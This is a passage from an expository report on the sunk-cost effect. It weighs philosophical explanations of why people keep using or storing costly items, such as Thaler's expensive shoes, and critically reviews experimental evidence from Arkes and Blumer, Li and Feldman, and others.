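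The pressure to honor a sunk cost can't come from diachronic misfortune alone either. Someone who rents an expensive raincoat for a camping trip and gets perfect weather would have done better not to rent it, yet feels no pressure to walk around in it. Doody argues that this is because wearing it would fool nobody. Going to the opera might fool people, because they can't see that you would rather be at home. He concludes that people feel pressure to honor a sunk cost when giving up would reveal their misfortune and carrying on could hide it.

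The economics paper *Rationalising the Past* expresses a similar motive as a formula, using the example of a family with $40 tickets to a game. The family puts weight α on its actual payoff and weight β on how far that payoff falls short of the best it could have had while doing what it ended up doing.

If Ben throws out the shoes, he loses $300. He also regrets the full $300, because someone who was never going to wear them again could have saved it by not buying them. His total is −300(α + β), where α is the weight he puts on losses and β the weight he puts on regret. If he wears them for another day, the pain raises his loss to the equivalent of $320, but he has nothing to regret, because he couldn't have worn them without buying them. That total is −320α, so he wears them if 20α is less than 300β. Anna, who paid $30, wears hers only if 20α is less than 30β, so the wish to make the purchase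 look sensible must be ten times as strong to get her to wear them. If the shoes had been free, both would throw them out, because neither would have anything to regret.

The formula doesn't show that the wish is reasonable. Ben's shoes fit well in the shop, so it isn't obvious why he should mind that a sensible purchase went wrong. Doody answers that people depend on working with others, and others prefer partners who are predictable and usually succeed. Since outsiders rarely know how somebody reached a decision, they judge it partly by how it turned out. A wrong prediction about oneself is especially embarrassing because people are supposed to know themselves best. Over time, Doody suggests, people came to want a flattering and plausible story about themselves for its own sake, much as they like sweet things even without sugar.

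An obvious objection is that this gives Ben a reason to care about his story but not about the $300. Doody illustrates it with opera tickets that explode if nobody uses them. Going to the opera would be rational, but only to stay alive, not because of what the ticket cost. He replies that paying for a ticket and having a reason to use it are much more closely connected in his own argument. A ticket need not be explosive, but he thinks nobody can pay for one on purpose and then stay at home without revealing a misfortune.

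Doody adds a second reply, which follows Kelly. If honoring a sunk cost means being moved by the bare fact of having paid, perhaps nobody ever does it, and the standard examples are not examples of it. If the phrase covers people like the reluctant operagoer, they may have a good reason for what they do. Doody concludes that there is no fallacy in either case, because a fallacy must be both irrational and common. By the definition used in this report, though, the operagoer does honor a sunk cost.

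Doody's first reply works less well for shoes. He remarks that people can hide their feelings about the opera more easily than unused tickets. Painful shoes are easier to hide than the discomfort of wearing them, since people will notice a limp but won't see shoes left in a closet. Ben may have to wear the shoes now and then if he has shown them off at work, but otherwise he can stop wearing them without revealing anything to anyone else.

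He would still know about them himself. Doody thinks people also tell these stories to themselves, and keeping the shoes in the closet lets Ben go on believing that he will wear them one day. If his pride is worth protecting at all, storing the shoes protects it nearly as well as wearing them and takes up only a little space. A $300 mistake is also more embarrassing than a $30 one, so he may have reason to store expensive shoes for longer. Doody's argument is therefore a better defense of keeping expensive shoes in the closet, which Thaler thought could not be rational, than of wearing them.

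### Whether a past payment can change what an outcome is worth

Thaler could reply that the wish for a flattering story is a weakness, and that a sensible person would admit the mistake. The dispute is then about what is worth caring about. Promises show that the past can sometimes affect how good a present outcome is. Bass asks whether a theory based only on consequences can allow for that.

One could say that someone who has made a promise values being a person who keeps promises, and would stop being one by breaking it. Bass is suspicious of this argument because it relabels a fact about the past as something the person has now. Ben could equally say that he values being someone who honors sunk costs. Bass concludes that the standard theory of rational choice is incomplete, and that a better theory would have to distinguish keeping a promise from at least some cases of honoring a sunk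 cost.

Consistency alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Kauppinen points out that people can consistently prefer one band to another and still prefer to use the ticket they paid for. He adopts the philosopher John Broome's principle that it is rational to prefer one alternative to another only if they differ in some way that is good or bad. For example, breaking a promise lets somebody down, and abandoning a symphony leaves its first half without a second. By the same principle, discarding Ben's shoes would have to be bad in some way that discarding Anna's is not.

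To test this with Jerry's pill, suppose Ben and everyone who knows what he paid for the shoes forget the price. Ben can no longer learn anything from the price, and he has no expensive mistake to hide. Kauppinen thinks Jerry would still have his reason after forgetting, because his worst years would still have served a purpose. If paying $300 had in itself made it better for Ben to wear the shoes, he would still have a reason too, but it is hard to say what that reason would be.

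## What the experiments show

Other researchers have since asked people whether Thaler's predictions about the shoes describe them, and have studied how past payments affect the use of theater tickets and gyms. They have also used hypothetical questions about ski trips and airplanes to find out why people honor sunk costs.

### Asking people about the shoes

Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, knew of no direct test of Thaler's predictions about the shoes before their own. Their study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. They recruited 1,007 Americans online and gave each a random half of a long list of problems, most of them experiments that Thaler discussed in his 1999 article.

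In the shoes problem, 507 people rated from 1 to 5 how accurately two statements applied to them. One was that the more they had paid for the shoes, the more often they would try to wear them, and the other was that the more they had paid, the longer they would keep them in the closet. The statement about keeping the shoes averaged 3.45, which is clearly above the midpoint of 3, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.33). The statement about wearing them averaged 3.10 (*d* = 0.07). Li and Feldman report a one-tailed *p* = .051 for that small difference, which counts only averages above the midpoint as evidence against chance. The usual two-tailed figure would be about .10.

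The number 3 may not be the right one to compare these averages with. Someone who ignores the price entirely should rate both statements 1, so even an average of 3.10 could be a sign of the sunk-cost effect. The answers about wearing were as spread out as if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the five ratings, so many people must have agreed with the statement and many others disagreed. But ratings above 1 could also have other causes, since people tend to agree with plausible statements about themselves and may have imagined the expensive shoes as better made and so worth keeping longer.

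Li and Feldman did not vary the price of the shoes, have anyone wear them, or test Thaler's third prediction, that the buyer eventually throws the shoes away whatever they cost. A better questionnaire would change only the price. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes a similar problem about coffee from Stanovich and West (2008). Everyone chooses between a shop ten minutes away by car that charges them $1.50 and a shop half a block away that charges $2.00. In one version they have just paid $50 for the discount card that gets them the $1.50 price, and in the other they have paid nothing. They like both coffees equally, so only the $50 should make the two groups choose differently. A version about painful shoes, with a price of $30 for one group and $300 for the other, would compare Anna with Ben.

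Li and Feldman did make a comparison like this for Thaler's basketball game in the snow. Of 502 people, 32 percent said they would go if they had paid $40 for the tickets, but only 14 percent if friends had given them the tickets. This supports Jeffrey's remark that he and Thaler would have gone if they had paid, although about two thirds of people would still stay at home. Because the same people answered both versions, some may have guessed that the payment was supposed to matter.

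Li and Feldman also asked these people about the man with tennis elbow, and only 24 percent would keep playing. They count this as a failure of Thaler's prediction and suggest that the sunk-cost effect may not appear when people expect physical pain. If they are right, Ben should stop wearing his shoes about as soon as Anna does. But they didn't ask anyone about a version with a free membership, so there is nothing to compare the 24 percent with. If they had asked only about the paid basketball tickets, they would have found 68 percent staying at home and might have concluded that the payment did not matter there either.

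The same people agreed more with the statement about keeping the shoes than with the one about wearing them, a statistically significant difference (*d* = 0.19). This fits Thaler's 1999 explanation that storing the shoes puts off the loss without the pain of wearing them. Thaler thought that wearing the shoes might be rational but that keeping them unworn could not be, so people were more willing to admit to the behavior he considered irrational.

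### Theater tickets and gym visits

Arkes and Blumer varied the price of something people actually bought. They sold season tickets for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–1983 season to the first 60 people who asked, at the normal price of $15 or a discount of $2 or $7. They set the prices in random order, and the ticket seller said the discounts were part of a promotion. Buyers asked for a ticket before they learned of any discount, so those who paid more should not have been keener on theater to begin with. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples, and counted how many tickets the other 54 used by collecting color-coded stubs.

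| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets each than people who had received a discount. In the second half, the gap was about 0.3 and not statistically significant. Arkes and Blumer concluded that the sunk-cost effect lasted six months after the purchase and then disappeared.

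The study is weak evidence that price affects attendance and weaker evidence that the effect fades. The first-half differences are significant only in one-tailed tests. Two-tailed tests would give *p* between .07 and .08 for both, above the usual .05 threshold. When Arkes and Blumer analyzed all three prices and both halves of the season together, the only significant result was that people used fewer tickets in the second half. They did not find a significant change in the gap between the price groups from one half to the next, which they would have needed to show that the effect faded.

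The size of the discount also made almost no difference. People who paid $8 used about as many tickets in the first half as people who paid $13, although mental accounting predicts they would use fewer. Perhaps getting any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing. Arkes and Blumer reasonably doubt that people with a discount stayed away because they had more money for other entertainment, since a $2 discount came to only about six cents a week. But with fewer than 20 people in each group, the study can't rule out that the full-price group happened to like theater more.

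Gourville and Soman found a clearer pattern at a health club that billed its members twice a year. Attendance was highest in the months when members paid, then declined until the next bill. This is what payment depreciation predicts, and the members were spending their own time and money. But a bill also reminds people that they belong to a gym, and those who have just decided to renew may be especially determined to exercise. The pattern also doesn't show that someone who pays $600 goes more often than someone who pays $300, because it comes from comparing months after a payment, not members who paid different prices.

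Attendance at the theater and the health club changed over months, whereas Thaler's buyer may keep expensive shoes for years. If the $300 stopped affecting Ben after six months, it might explain why he wore the shoes a few more times, but not why they were still in his closet three years later. However, a payment's effect on using something may fade faster than its effect on keeping it. Going to the gym takes effort every time, so the payment may soon stop motivating people to go. Leaving shoes in a closet takes no effort, so even a slight reluctance to write off the $300 could keep them there.

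Results with real money are mixed. Białek and Biesiada (2025), in *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, cite an experiment by Negrini and colleagues that found the reverse of the sunk-cost effect when real money was at stake, although imaginary scenarios had produced the usual effect. They also cite work by Sweis and colleagues in which mice, rats and humans all showed a sunk-cost effect for time spent in foraging tasks. Mice presumably don't worry about looking foolish, so if the effect has the same cause in mice and people, the wish to hide a mistake cannot fully explain it.

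### Ski trips and radar planes

In one of Arkes and Blumer's best-known problems, people imagine that they have bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expect to enjoy more. They then discover that the trips are on the same weekend and that they cannot return or sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer attribute this to the larger sunk cost, since otherwise everyone should choose the trip they expect to enjoy more.

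A later experiment in the same paper suggests that the original result may have had little to do with sunk costs. Students imagined that a radio station had offered them a free trip to either place. They still expected to prefer Wisconsin, but learned that the Michigan trip was worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Of 86 students, 44 chose Michigan, or 51 percent, compared with 54 percent in the version where they had paid for both trips. Arkes and Blumer used the free version to test whether the effect is stronger when people's own money is at stake, but it also serves as a control, because nobody in it had a sunk cost to honor. Perhaps the students assumed that a more expensive trip must be better, whatever the problem said about their preferences.

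The original result was not very stable either. When Arkes and Blumer gave the paid version to another 181 students, to see whether studying economics made a difference, only 61 (34 percent) chose Michigan, a smaller share than when both trips were free. The economics students had covered sunk costs in their textbook and lectures that semester, but they chose Michigan about as often as psychology students who had never taken an economics course.

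The sunk-cost effect looks much larger in a problem about an airline. Its president has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect, and the project is 90 percent complete when a competitor starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 percent of the research funds to finish the plane. In another version, the company has not started, and an employee suggests spending its last $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students would spend the money.

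The two versions differ in more than past spending. In the first, a relatively small sum completes a nearly finished plane, while in the second, $1 million has to pay for the whole plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed that students might expect a $1 million plane to be inferior, so they ran the second version again with a budget of $10 million. Again only 10 of 60 would go ahead. But the larger budget made the remaining cost much higher than in the first version, so someone who looked only at the future could still answer the two differently, as with the half-built bridge. Finishing the plane may still be a bad idea because the competitor's is better, but the gap between 85 and 17 percent does not measure the sunk-cost effect alone.

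Arkes and Blumer also asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. The average estimate was 41 percent among students whose company had already invested and 34 percent among the others. Some of the first group may have been looking for a reason to carry on, while others may have thought a nearly finished project had better prospects. Arkes and Blumer say they do not know whether the higher estimates led people to continue, resulted from their decision to continue, or both. If the same thing happens with shoes, Ben may persuade himself that the leather is about to soften, while Anna, whose feet hurt just as much, does not. He would then wear his shoes because of a mistaken belief about the future, without consciously trying to get his $300 worth.

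When the problem described the company in the third person, 37 of 58 students (64 percent) would finish the plane, compared with 85 percent when the student was its president. The difference fits Doody's suggestion that people want their own decisions to look successful. It also fits mental accounting, because giving up closes the president's own account. But most students would continue even when the mistake was someone else's, so neither protecting their own reputations nor avoiding the pain of their own loss can explain the whole result.

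### How a second loss feels

Thaler's 1980 derivation assumes that a new loss hurts less when people add it to an earlier one. In a 1990 paper, Thaler and Eric Johnson tested this assumption more directly by asking students whether losing $9 would hurt more by itself or after an earlier loss. When the earlier loss was $30, 55 percent said the $9 would hurt more after it, and 13 percent said it would hurt more by itself. When the earlier loss was $250, the students were almost evenly divided.

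Li and Feldman found even stronger evidence against the assumption. Of 253 people, 86 percent said that losing $9 would hurt more after losing $30 than it would by itself. The share was 83 percent when the earlier loss was $250 and 79 percent when it was $1,000. Some of them may have been reporting how bad they would feel about both losses together, and sore feet are not the same as losing $9. Still, if people who have lost $250 become more sensitive to another loss, having paid $300 for the shoes should make a painful day in them harder for Ben to bear.

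The 1999 explanation does not depend on this assumption. Ben can find every painful day worse because of what he paid and still prefer to keep his account open, as long as closing it would be even worse. The answers about the $9 loss are therefore a reason to prefer the 1999 explanation to the 1980 derivation.

Li and Feldman's other results support mental accounting more generally, with some exceptions. In the theater problem, 77 percent of people would buy a ticket after losing one, compared with 90 percent after losing the same amount in cash. The original gap was much larger. An earlier payment makes people less willing to spend more in this problem, but seems to make them more willing in the radar-plane problem. Mental accounting can explain both, because a second ticket adds to the cost of the same play, while finishing the plane offers some hope of closing the account without a loss.

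The calculator problem did not replicate. Only 11 percent would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, and 7 percent would do so for a $125 one, which was not a statistically significant difference. Li and Feldman point out that the drive might now cost more than $5, which would explain why hardly anyone wanted to make it. We can therefore learn little from the result about whether people still compare a saving with the price of the item.

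Priolo, Stablum and colleagues (2026), in *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, tested a range of mental accounting effects on 5,589 people and replicated 133 of 147. The effects were sometimes weaker in poorer countries than in richer ones. The results are strong evidence that mental accounting is not limited to American students. They support Thaler's explanation of the shoes only indirectly, because people can keep separate mental accounts for different kinds of spending without letting a past payment decide whether they wear painful shoes.

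### Waste, time and other motives

The idea that people follow a rule against waste has weaker support. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three experiments that Arkes published in 1996, using 659 people. They again found that a wish to avoid waste affected people's judgments in a scenario about a movie package and their choices in one about a tent-making project, but they did not find this effect in a scenario about a tax program. Both effects were small and smaller than Arkes had estimated. A dislike of waste probably influences some decisions, but these results do not suggest that it is strong enough to explain the sunk-cost effect by itself.

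Comparing time with money may help separate the two explanations. In one problem by Dilip Soman, someone earns a theater ticket by working 15 hours for one professor and a rock concert ticket by working 5 hours for another. Both events fall on the same evening, and the person expects to enjoy the concert more. In 2001, Soman found that the sunk-cost effect was weaker for time than for money, according to *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023), an attempt to replicate his work. He also found that the effect for time became stronger when he made it easier for people to account for time as they do for money.

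If Soman was right, his result favors mental accounting over a simple rule against waste. Fifteen hours of work for an unused ticket are surely wasted, but people may find it harder to keep a mental account of hours than of dollars. Heath's finding that people have trouble counting time against a budget of money supports this explanation. Soman's result would also suggest that Ben keeps wearing his shoes more because of the $300 he paid than because of the hours he has already spent limping in them.

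Sunk cost effects may not have a single explanation. Białek and Biesiada gave 198 people seven problems from Arkes and Blumer's paper to see whether those who honored sunk costs in one also did so in the others. They measured this with ω, a statistic that is higher when answers to different questions are more closely related. Researchers usually want ω to be at least 0.7, but it was 0.57. Choices in the ski-trip and TV-dinner problems were almost unrelated to the rest. In a second experiment, with 197 people and 12 more varied problems, answers were even less consistent.

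Most of the consistency in the first experiment came from four versions of the radar-plane problem. In at least one of these, the company had not yet invested anything, so the answers may have been consistent partly because some people simply liked the idea of the plane. This makes the case for a general tendency to honor sunk costs look even weaker.

Białek and Biesiada think the most likely reason is that different problems bring out different motives, such as disliking losses, wanting to be consistent and wanting to look persistent to others. People may therefore finish a plane for one reason and keep shoes for another. An airline president who abandons a $10 million project has to explain the decision to other people, whereas Ben can leave his shoes in the closet without explanation. The size of the effect in the radar-plane problem is therefore a poor guide to how long Ben will keep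 his shoes.
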